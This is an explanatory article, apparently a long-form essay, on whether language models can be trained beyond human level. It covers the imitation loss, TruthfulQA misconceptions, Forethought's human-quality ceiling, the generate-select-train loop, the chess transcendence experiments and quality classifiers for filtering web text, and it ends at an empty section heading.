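# Training data better than human work, and whether synthetic data can supply it

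## The argument that future models need better data than people write

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Developers first train the program on a very large body of text, mostly written by people, to produce a base model. They then train it further with worked examples, human ratings and practice problems to turn it into the kind of assistant that people use. Everything used in these stages counts as training data.

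Developers have long improved their models by training them on more and better human text, but both the amount and the quality of that text are limited. The limit on quality gets less attention. A model that does a job as well as a good expert has little to learn from the work of average practitioners, and the work of other good experts mostly demonstrates what the model can already do. Several researchers have concluded that future models will need data better than anything people write, and that this data will have to be synthetic, meaning produced by models or other programs.

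### What imitation training fits

Imitation training means training a model to predict the next piece of human-made data, so that its outputs match the distribution of that data. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model so that the token which really came next would have received a higher probability. The score that training tries to lower is the cross-entropy loss:

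L = −E[log₂ q(x | c)]

Here c is the preceding text, x is the token that followed it, q is the probability the model gave to x, and E is the average over the training text. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of one bit, and one given a probability of one eighth has a loss of three bits. Researchers often report the perplexity, 2 to the power L, because it is easier to picture. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports a perplexity of about 12.5 for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on text held out from its training. This is the same uncertainty as in a random choice among twelve or thirteen equally likely tokens.

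Under this formula, training pushes a model towards what people write, even when that takes it further from the truth. Suppose that 70 of every 100 writers finish the sentence about Australia with "Canberra" and 30 with "Sydney". A model that gives the two words 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.88 bits. A model that gives the correct word 99% and the wrong one 1% has a loss of 2.00 bits, because the loss is large each time a writer gets the capital wrong. In general, the loss equals the entropy of the writers' distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the writers'. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the same optimum for whole documents: the ideal base model matches the distribution of its training text, and real text contains errors and half-truths.

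The mix of authors a model imitates does change with the prompt. Tom Cunningham of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, argues in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) that because people tend to write about what they know, a model will answer a question about insects like an entomologist and a question about astrology like an astrologer. The best fit to human text reproduces whoever usually writes on a subject, which helps in entomology because those writers tend to know about insects.

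*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat common human falsehoods, using 817 questions that some people answer wrongly out of superstition or misinformation. The best model tested, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, against 94% for a human participant with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but uninformative answer about glass, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, so the scores overstate how often it erred in ordinary use. But the larger models did better on questions with the same wording that involved no misconception, so the trend probably arose because models imitate falsehoods in their training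 data. *Truthful AI* (2021) argued that a bigger model will stop making arithmetic slips that come from a poor fit to the data, but will still repeat falsehoods the data contain, because repeating them is part of a good fit.

These are old models, and Kalai and colleagues list later training methods that have reduced common misconceptions. Those methods add a reward for answers that people or other models prefer, so their success is not evidence that imitating web text alone would have reduced these misconceptions.

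A model trained to imitate text can also be less accurate than the text itself. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will produce falsehoods even when its training text contains none, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that the model could learn from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

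### Three kinds of shortage, and a ceiling

People who say that AI is running out of data can mean quite different things. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, separates them, with credit to Herbie Bradley:

- Data quantity is the number of examples of a kind the developer already has, such as more encyclopedia articles, or more coding exercises at the same level of difficulty.
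- Data quality is how well the examples demonstrate a skill. An expert's step-by-step solution to a hard problem raises it, and so does throwing out bad examples.
- Data coverage is the range of skills on show. A collection of finished financial spreadsheets contains nothing about the order in which an analyst builds one, and adding more finished spreadsheets will not help.

The argument about future models concerns data quality and depends on what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, which is the best data that can come from human experts or from things people have built. A recording of an expert designing an experiment is near the ceiling, as is an exercise in which a model must rebuild a complicated piece of existing software. Demonstrations by a skilled undergraduate are below it.

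Forethought admits that the ceiling is vague. An expert may set a problem that no person can solve but whose solution the expert could check. If a model solves it, the solution lies above the ceiling, even though a person set the problem and checked the answer. The ceiling also differs by skill, and a model may be at the ceiling in competition mathematics but far below it in, for example, judging which research project is worth a year's work.

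With those terms the argument goes as follows.

1. How well a model performs a skill depends in large part on how well its training data demonstrate that skill.
2. Past improvements in data quality moved data up towards the human-quality ceiling. Developers filtered out poor text, made more text resembling the best, and in recent years paid experts to write.
3. Above the ceiling there is no existing stock to draw on, since no person has done the work that such data would record.
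4. So once a model reaches the ceiling in some skill, developers who want further gains from better data must construct that data, and can no longer extract it.

It is nearly true by definition that no existing stock of human writing is better than the best human work. The claim that a model's capability depends on the quality of its data is empirical, and it needs some care, because a model might get more out of its data than any of the writers put in. The dispute between prediction and imitation, covered below, is about that possibility. People who accept the conclusion disagree mostly about how much harder it is to construct good data than to collect it.

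### Silver and Sutton, and Forethought's forecast

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, April 2025) is the best-known version of the argument. Richard Sutton holds a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. David Silver, his former doctoral student, led work at DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay with Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that methods which learn using large amounts of computation have beaten methods which build in human insight.

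Silver and Sutton argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used or will soon use most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. That data can't include theorems and discoveries nobody has made yet. They also reject using one fixed program to generate synthetic examples, because its data would stay at the same standard while the learner kept improving and eventually surpassed it. The source of data has to improve with the learner, so they want systems to learn from their own attempts at tasks.

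Silver and Sutton see a second limit in how a system's proposals are graded. When an expert judges a proposal before anyone has tried it, the system cannot learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. They contrast an expert who judges a cake recipe on paper with a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty. The second judgment also comes from a human, but it measures a consequence. They also argue that a model trained on the thoughts and expert answers of a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and that getting past that way of thinking required experiments on the world.

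The essay's weak point is its evidence about the present. Silver and Sutton write that progress from human data alone is demonstrably slowing, but they cite no measurement. Many of the successes they cite come from games, where the rules determine who won. They concede that earlier systems of this type never moved from simulators with exact rewards to open-ended problems, and their confident claim that newer ones will is a forecast.

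In an essay published in September 2026, Forethought accepts that data quality gets harder to improve above the ceiling, and considers how much this would matter in a software intelligence explosion. This is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster on a roughly constant stock of chips. Forecasts of such a period usually extend the past trend in software efficiency, in which the same capability has taken less and less computation. Forethought thinks it plausible that a large part of the measured trend came from better data. If so, extending the trend assumes that data quality will keep rising as easily as it did when there were experts to copy.

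Forethought expects the need for better data to cause a one-time slowdown but not a halt. In its example, which uses invented durations, going from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI might take four months without this problem, and going from there to superintelligence might take one more. With the problem, the steps might take six months and a month and a half. Both steps take 50% longer, but the second is still four times as fast as the first. Forethought reasons that neither step can draw on a stock of human data, so both become harder to a similar degree and progress still accelerates as it otherwise would have. Forethought would be surprised if such slowdowns, combined with those from human data becoming less relevant as methods change, made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

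Forethought argues that progress would not halt, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, so people and models can keep producing useful practice material beyond their own level. A model can also spend a long time on a problem, and developers can then train it to give the same answer quickly. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, or of the same model given more time to search or think.

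In many areas, developers have already pushed their data close to the ceiling. If software progress has not slowed in those areas, which Forethought finds plausible, then the slowdown the essay describes is small. Forethought also describes how progress could instead run faster than the past trend suggests. If the difficulty grows gradually as data approach the ceiling, the past trend already includes a growing drag, which stops growing once data pass the ceiling. Forethought leans towards the view that the difficulty rises abruptly at the ceiling, because extracting data and constructing data are different jobs.

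The essay doesn't measure the 50%, so the number should be treated only as an illustration. The more important assumption is that the handicap stays the same size at every step. This would fail if data got harder to construct as a model moved further above human level, for example because nobody could tell which of its answers were right. In discussing coverage, Forethought also notes that models often learn less from AI-generated data than from human data, and that purely synthetic sets often do worse than mixtures that keep some human text.

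### Four meanings of "better than humans"

Whether data or a model exceeds human level depends on which humans it is compared with and how their answers are combined. Cunningham distinguishes four standards, which he calls weak, medium, strong and super-strong. Each compares average squared error over a set of questions.

For example, two people, Ann and Ben, each estimate two quantities whose true value is 100. Ann says 102 and 108, and Ben says 106 and 102. Ann's squared errors are 4 and 64, which average 34, and Ben's are 36 and 4, which average 20. In the last column, Ben errs by the same amounts but in the other direction, and says 94 and 98.

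| Standard | What the model must beat | Error to beat | Error to beat if Ben guesses low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average person's error | 27 | 27 |
| Medium | The error of the averaged answer | 20.5 | 6.5 |
| Strong | The error of the best person (Ben) | 20 | 20 |
| Super-strong | The best person on each question | 4 | 4 |

A model that answers 103 both times has an error of 9. In the original case it beats Ann, Ben and their averaged answer, but loses to someone who knows to ask Ann the first question and Ben the second. If Ben guesses low, the same model also loses to the averaged answer. Cunningham points out that the medium and strong standards have no fixed order. As the two columns show, this is because averaging helps a great deal when people err in opposite directions and hardly at all when they err in the same direction. If the errors cancelled exactly, the averaged answer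 would beat even the best person on each question.

Cunningham's main claim is that a model can pass some of these standards by imitation, without better data. It can average out errors or speak like the right specialist on every subject, and either can take it past the best single person. He thinks a model needs something more to meet the super-strong standard.

A model might surpass the people whose writing it learns from by combining facts that no one person holds. Suppose a quantity depends on two switches, and everyone has seen that it is 8 with both off. Ann has also seen it fall to 4 with only the first on, and Ben has seen it fall to 6 with only the second on. If the effects add up, the value with both on is 8 − 4 − 2 = 2. Neither Ann nor Ben could work this out alone, but a model trained on what both of them wrote could. Cunningham also suggests that a model might find a pattern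 in recorded observations that people have overlooked, or turn people's ability to recognise good work into an ability to produce it. As an example of the latter, he cites a system trained on human ratings of summaries, whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. He doubts that the comparison was quite fair, since the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters scored.

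He found little firm evidence of superhuman answers in 2023, partly because many tests treat human labels as the truth. On such tests, a model loses a point when it answers correctly but the labeller was wrong.

### Prediction and imitation

The sharpest objection to the argument is that training on human text does not limit a model to human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, made this objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2023. He starts by observing that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it.

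One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person writing the page picks 89 and 97, multiplies them, and writes down 8,633 before the two primes. A model that has just read 8,633 must factor it to predict what comes next, which nobody can do for large primes. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model must work out how the experiment came out, while the researchers only had to copy the result from their instruments. A person may also spend days on a page that the model must predict token by token, with a small, fixed amount of computation for each token. Someone who can predict your mistakes need not be prone to them. The essay compares this to an actress who plays your character, errors included, but is not as error-prone as you are.

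Yudkowsky later restated, in the discussion under the essay, that he was answering people who say that training AI to imitate human text cannot make it smarter than the text. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, also argues against treating the smartest author as an upper limit on an AI's intelligence.

One experiment supports part of this argument. Shlegeris and colleagues had 60 people play a game in which they read web text and guessed each next token. The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters, tiny even then, was more accurate than every player. Seven people who played for roughly five hours did no better than the rest. The gap narrowed considerably when only whole-word tokens were counted, so some of it comes from the odd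 way models split words, or from something related. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* gives another reason for caution.

That 2024 paper points out that a model can store far more general knowledge than a person, which may explain some of its lead. It also points out that a good predictor may still plan poorly.

The same experiment also supports the other side, because skill at prediction did not bring equal skill in the output. GPT-3 predicted text far better than people did, but according to Shlegeris and colleagues, people generally rated language models of that period below humans at answering questions and writing code.

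Critics commenting on Yudkowsky's essay explain how that can happen. One objects that we can infer little about what a trained system will do from what its loss function favours. Another observes that training would count text beyond any author's ability as a prediction error, since no source would have produced it. Similarly, an actress who could ace an exam will still give wrong answers when she plays a careless student. The misconceptions that Lin and colleagues recorded look like this kind of imitation, though nobody has shown that GPT-3 had learned the right answers.

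In a hypothetical example from Cunningham, the question "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" calls for the answer a person would give, while a sentence that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" calls for the observation itself. If a model had picked up a regularity in the sky that astronomers had missed, it should answer the question as astronomers would but complete the sentence more accurately. Cunningham knew of no clear real case of this.

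Yudkowsky is right that next-token prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. But models still need better data, because a model trained only to predict people will tend to answer a request for a proof or a diagnosis with what people would have written. Getting its best answer requires some score other than resemblance to human text. A later reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay said the question of a purely predictive model was academic by 2024, because developers were by then adding synthetic data and other kinds of training.

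### Generate, select, train

That other score usually comes from a three-step loop. First, a generator, which is a model or program, produces many candidates, such as games, proofs, solutions or rewritten pages. Next, a verifier checks which are good. The verifier may be the rules of a game, a proof checker, an answer key, a set of software tests, another model or a person. Finally, developers train a model on the accepted candidates, or reward it for producing them, and use the improved model as the next generator. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, which started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

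The loop can make a model better than its starting data because it needs only occasional success. If a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, the probability that it succeeds at least once in twenty independent tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the verifier can pick out the correct attempt, the developer gets a good example of something the model usually gets wrong, without a person having to write it. Without selection, the developer would be training the model on its own average work, and doing that repeatedly can cause model collapse, in which the model loses accuracy and rare content.

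The quality of the new data depends on the verifier's mistakes. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of the incorrect ones, then out of 1,000 attempts by the model that succeeds one time in ten, it accepts 100 correct answers and 45 incorrect ones. Selection raises the share of correct answers from 10% to 69%. On harder problems, where the model succeeds one time in a hundred, the same verifier accepts 10 correct answers and about 50 incorrect ones, so only 17% of the selected data are correct. Forethought's constant handicap therefore requires verifiers that get more accurate as the problems get harder.

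## A chess model that outplays the people it learned from

Even without a verifier to check its answers, a model can sometimes outperform everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on chess games between weak and middling players. Two of the three played better than anyone whose games they had learned from. The researchers call this transcendence, which means that a model scores higher than the best single source of its training data. Such a result is not usually expected. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that developers do not generally intend an imitator to outperform the expert it copies.

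### Training on weak players' games

The data came from Lichess, a free chess website that publishes its users' games. Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games from January to October 2023 and made three datasets, which left out players rated above 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Lichess rates players with a system called Glicko-2, and its average player is rated about 1500. A player rated 500 above their opponent should take roughly 95% of the points in a match.

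On each dataset they trained a model with 50 million parameters, named ChessFormer 1000, 1300 or 1500 after the cutoff. They gave the model each game as a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6" and trained it to predict the next character. The strings included the result of the game but not the players' ratings. The model never received the rules or a view of the board, so it had to keep track of the pieces from the list of moves, as a person does in blindfold chess. It could write illegal moves, and it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal one in five tries.

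To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong open-source chess engine, at three of its weaker settings. They had first given those settings Lichess ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by playing them against bots with known ratings.

ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when they nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed the ratings of the players it learned from. When the models chose moves at random according to their learned probabilities, none was rated higher than the best players in its data. The comparison is indirect because the models never played the people they learned from. But the ratings of the Stockfish settings were uncertain by only 45 to 60 points, which is small compared with the gains of roughly 500 and 200 points.

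The older Maia chess networks had already shown this effect. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the nine networks, each trained to predict human moves using 12 million games by players at one rating level between 1100 and 1900. A Maia network plays the move it predicts is most likely. The network trained on players rated around 1100 had a Lichess blitz rating of 1487, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, name this gap as the main inspiration for their work. Lichess' announcement, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, had offered an explanation, likening the weakest Maia to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out.

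### Why copying cannot beat the best player

Zhang and colleagues prove when this can happen in an idealised setting. There are k experts, and expert i plays move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y | x). For each position in the training data, one expert, chosen at random, supplies the move. A model with unlimited data that minimises the cross-entropy loss will learn the average of the experts:

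f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)]

Each move earns a reward, such as the chance of winning after it, and R(f) is player f's average reward over the test positions. Transcendence means the model's R is greater than that of every expert.

Their Proposition 1 is that a model which samples its moves from f̄ can never achieve this. The proof is short:

1. Drawing a move from f̄ amounts to picking an expert at random and letting that expert move.
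2. The model's expected reward in any position is therefore the average of the experts' expected rewards there.
3. Averaged over all positions, this gives R(f̄) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)].
4. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

If one expert finds the best move 50% of the time and another 70%, a perfect imitator of the pair finds it 60% of the time. The imitator can at most tie with the best expert, and only when all the experts are equally good.

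### Turning imitation into a vote

Developers can change how a trained model picks its output by setting the temperature, written τ. In the usual formula, a move with learned probability p gets the weight p^(1/τ), and the program then rescales the weights to add up to one. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as the model learned them. Suppose it gives two moves 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 69% and 31%, and at 0.1 they become 98% and 2%. Near zero the model always plays the more probable move. (The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula, but it has the same limit.)

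The learned probabilities are the average of the experts' own, so the most probable move is the one with the most support among them. Sampling at a low temperature favors that move and so works like a majority vote. Proposition 2 shows that sampling beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always playing the most probable move also beats the best expert. This is because the reward from sampling approaches the reward from always playing that move as the temperature approaches zero.

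Two further propositions describe cases where the vote does outperform the experts. Proposition 3 needs only one expert, who knows the best move but sometimes moves at random. If there are 20 legal moves and the expert moves at random 30% of the time, the best move gets 71.5% of the probability and each of the others gets 1.5%. A low-temperature model plays the best move every time, so it outperforms the expert it copied.

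In Proposition 4, each expert is perfect in one area and guesses everywhere else. With five experts, five equally common areas and ten possible answers to each question, an expert is right 28% of the time. On any question, the averaged distribution gives 28% to the right answer and 8% to each of the nine wrong ones. Sampling at a temperature of 1 is also right 28% of the time, as Proposition 1 requires, but the vote is always right because it picks the most probable answer.

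The errors in these cases never favour any one wrong answer, which makes them easy to outvote. Suppose more modestly that five players each find the best move 60% of the time and that their errors are independent. The probability that at least three of them find it is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

With 25 players the majority is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 players about 98%. But if all five players make the same blunder, voting doesn't correct it. Voting can also make a common mistake more common. If 60% of players at some level fall for the same losing move, a majority of 101 such players chooses it about 98% of the time. The same is true of facts. If 70 of 100 writers name the same city as the capital of Australia, a model trained on their writing and sampled at a low temperature names that city every time, whether it is Canberra or Sydney.

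Whether the experts make the same errors can matter more than how often they err. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts who both usually choose badly. If each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a blunder, but a different blunder from the other's, the average gives 40% to the best move and 30% to each blunder, so the best move wins the vote.

### Where the chess model gains its points

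In real chess, almost every position after about the fifteenth move is new, so there are often no earlier players' moves to count as votes. The model has to estimate what players would do there. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of games reflected which side was winning, although nobody had given it evaluations of positions. They take this as a sign that it can generalise from one game to another.

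The researchers also measured where the low temperature helped. ChessFormer 1000 played 100 games at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish setting. For every move it made, they drew 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised the average estimate from 37.8% to just under 40%, and in some positions it added more than five percentage points. In one example, White has pinned a black rook against the queen, and only one rook move avoids heavy losses. The model converges on that move as the temperature falls.

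This fits how weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably until they make a serious mistake. But the low temperature did not make the model a strong player. It chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

Voting gives a similar benefit in Go. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on a million positions chose the same move as KataGo, a strong Go program, in 20.9% of test positions, and that majority voting raised this to 27.9%. Zhang and colleagues also tried lower temperatures on language models with up to seven billion parameters, using questions about Wikipedia passages. The scores improved, but nobody compared the models with the people who wrote their training text, so this result supports the mechanism but does not show transcendence.

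### Does the vote need diverse players?

Zhang and colleagues think ChessFormer 1500 failed to outplay the people it learned from because its data were not diverse enough. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, so removing those errors leaves play at about a 1500 level. But a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player who makes random errors, presumably because 1500-rated players tend to overlook the same things.

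To check this, they took a million games from each dataset and looked at positions with more than 100 recorded moves. For each position, they calculated the entropy of the moves people chose and divided it by the logarithm of the number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all the legal moves are equally popular. The average fell as the dataset's cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

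The explanation predicts that order, but the test is weak. It leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. It measures how much players differ, not whether they make the same mistakes. The datasets also differ in the strength of their players, so diversity may not explain the order. All three models finished near 1500, so it is also possible that a small model that sees only a list of moves cannot play much better than that.

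Evidence from other chess models is mixed. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes an unrelated model with nearly the same name, separates the error in predicting human moves into a part that a better model could remove and a part inherent in the players' choices. The inherent part is large for weaker players, which supports the view that their games contain more random error for a vote to remove. But Lichess reports that every Maia plays above the level it was trained on. If this includes the networks trained on players rated well above 1500, voting can still help at levels where ChessFormer gained nothing.

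A better test would keep the experts equally good and change only how much their errors overlap. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by inventing both the experts and the facts. They took the structure of a large collection of real facts and replaced the names with fictional ones, producing 54,500 facts that connected about 25,000 people, places and other entities. No language model could have seen these facts before. Each simulated expert wrote short paragraphs from a partly incorrect copy of them. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the paragraphs and asked it to complete the facts.

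In one experiment, every expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Adding experts helped because it spread their false beliefs over more wrong answers, even though each expert still knew only 20% of the facts. This is much stronger evidence for the role of diversity than the chess data, although people's errors are rarely as independent as these were.

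### Combining what different experts know

Abreu and colleagues call this removal of scattered errors *skill denoising*. They describe two other ways an imitator can outperform all its sources.

*Skill selection* means answering each question as the right specialist would. It can work even when non-experts share a misconception, as long as experts write more than other people about their own subjects. Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply the answer to every question.

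Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each is right 70% of the time. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal text and the doctor writes 80% of the medical text, a model that samples its answers from the text is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time, without any change in sampling temperature. If both write equally about both subjects, the model is right 70% of the time. If each writes 80% of the text on the other's subject, the model is right 58% of the time.

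Abreu and colleagues prove a general condition for two experts, a and b. To beat both of them, the model needs

E[(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

where rₓ(a) is the expected reward of expert a on question x, g(a | x) is the share of the text about x that a wrote, and E is the average over test questions. In words, the expert who is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. Cunningham reaches a similar conclusion in his own model, and suggests that conspiracy theories and partisan politics may be subjects where the most talkative people are the least accurate.

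To test this, Abreu and colleagues divided the fictional facts into 5,000 areas, gave each expert different strengths, and varied how closely the experts kept to their own areas when writing. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose steadily as the experts wrote less about what they did not know.

*Skill generalization* is harder, because no expert knows the answer. One expert may know who wrote a film and another may know which award that writer won, but neither knows which award the film's writer won. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on single facts from all the experts, along with 80,000 examples that each combined two facts known to the same expert. The model then had to combine facts from different experts.

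The model got 34% of these right, although it recalled the single facts almost perfectly. A shortcut that guesses a common answer of the right type gets 20%. Rewording the single facts in various ways raised the model's score to 37%, and letting it name the intermediate person before answering raised it to over 60%. With that step written out, the model only has to recall two facts that some expert knew, so the problem becomes skill selection.

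Abreu and colleagues argue that a model will learn to combine facts when this is simpler than memorising the combined examples. A table of the single facts needs 54,500 entries, plus some fixed overhead for the procedure that chains two facts together, while memorising the combined examples takes 80,000. With more combined examples, memorising becomes less simple by comparison, and accuracy did rise as the researchers added them. But the number of such examples is limited, because a single expert knows only so many pairs of facts that connect.

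### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Cunningham describes five mechanisms by which an imitator could beat people, and Abreu and colleagues' three modes correspond to three of them. The other two require something beyond the work of skilled but imperfect writers.

| Cunningham's mechanism | Mode in Abreu and colleagues | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Skill denoising | Errors that differ from person to person |
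| Specialization | Skill selection | People who write mostly about what they know |
| Interpolation | Skill generalization | Facts held by different people that fit together |
| Priors | No direct match | A model whose assumptions fit the world better than people's do |
| Tacit knowledge | None | Human judgments, and a way to search for work that they favour |

As an example of interpolation, Cunningham cites research in which GPT-3 answered questions in Catalan fairly well, although Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text. He infers that it could give answers in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew. The knowledge would have come from text in other languages, so the model would be combining what it had learned rather than discovering something new.

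He uses "priors" to mean the assumptions that a person or a model brings to the evidence. His best evidence here comes from research since the 1950s, which has found that simple statistical formulas can beat experts at clinical judgments that depend on a few measurements.

Tacit knowledge is what people use in their judgments but cannot put into words. If a model has learned to predict which essays people find persuasive, a developer can use it to search for essays that people would find more persuasive than the ones they write themselves. This search goes beyond imitation because it needs a generator to propose essays and a verifier to score them.

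To meet Cunningham's super-strong standard, a model would need interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge.

### Evidence for skill that no source had

Imitation can therefore supply data that are better than any one person's work, by removing errors that people do not share and combining skills that different people have. Removing errors works only once. In the idealised setting, a second model trained on the low-temperature model's moves would learn to play the same moves, and another vote would change nothing. Combining skills can go further, as the two-fact experiment showed, but it still depends on what the sources collectively know.

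Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise. They mention another way to exceed the training data. Decision Transformer, an earlier system, learned from sequences of actions labelled with how well they turned out, and its users could then ask for a better result than any in the data. Abreu and colleagues' framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

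*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) offers some evidence that a model can learn a rule that was never directly shown in its training. Gray used a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours contain 1, and 0 otherwise. Gray trained a small transformer to predict several steps ahead, but left one of the eight possible three-cell patterns out of the scoring, so the model got no direct feedback on what should follow that pattern.

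Guessing from similar cases gives the wrong answer, because changing any one cell in a pattern reverses the result. The model could still learn the answer indirectly, because getting the hidden pattern wrong would also cause errors at later steps, in places that training did score. At first, only 8 of 80 training runs recovered the missing part of the rule. When Gray trained for longer on patterns that had failed, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. In a related task with a more complicated rule, every run succeeded when the model had to predict several steps, and none did when it had to predict only one.

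Gray's experiment shows that a transformer can work out something that no training example states. It does not show a model surpassing skilled people, because a computer generated the data by following a rule without error, and two steps of the data were enough to determine the missing answer. Gray leaves open when large language models trained on ordinary text do anything similar.

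## Filtered web text and paid experts

Voting and pooling get more out of whatever human work a model was trained on. Developers have also changed the training data itself, mainly by discarding most of the web and paying specialists to write what the web lacks. Both methods bring the data closer to the limit of human quality. Filtering also lets researchers test whether a model's capability depends on the quality of its data, because they can keep the model the same and swap the text.

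### How a classifier grades web pages

Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers first apply simple rules, such as dropping pages that repeat themselves. Many then use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each remaining page. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how one works:

1. Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Its instructions stressed school-level knowledge, to stop it favouring highly technical pages.
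2. Another model turned each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar content.
3. The developers fitted a formula that predicts the rating from the embedding: score = w · e(page) + b. Here e(page) is the embedding, and w and b are numbers that training adjusts.
4. They scored all 15 trillion tokens of their FineWeb dataset, rounded the scores, and kept the pages with 3 or more.

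This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original, which they named FineWeb-Edu. They then trained separate models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of each dataset. The filtered text raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 33% to 37%. Guessing gets 25%, so the margin over guessing grew by half. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

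The classifier's score imitates Llama's ratings and partly measures style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three classifiers, rewriting moved roughly 5% to 7% of pages over the usual threshold. Which dataset counts as higher quality also depends on the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu gave better results on exam-style benchmarks, while another dataset, filtered to resemble helpful answers and popular explanations, did better on two tests of common sense.

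That rival used a different kind of classifier, which learns to tell a reference set of good documents from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind gives document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / [p_good(x) + p_web(x)]

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference set and on the web. Suppose one type of page makes up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web, and another makes up 10% of both. The first scores 0.95 and the second 0.5, although the second is more typical of the reference set. The classifier mainly removes what is common on the web.

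Nait Saada and colleagues found that models trained on the selected pages could do better on benchmarks than models trained on the reference set itself, even when that set was large enough to train on. The reference set also contained mediocre documents resembling ordinary web pages, and the classifier marked those down too. A filter can therefore select data better than the developer's reference set, and is limited only by the pages available to it.

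### Seven years of data and seven years of models

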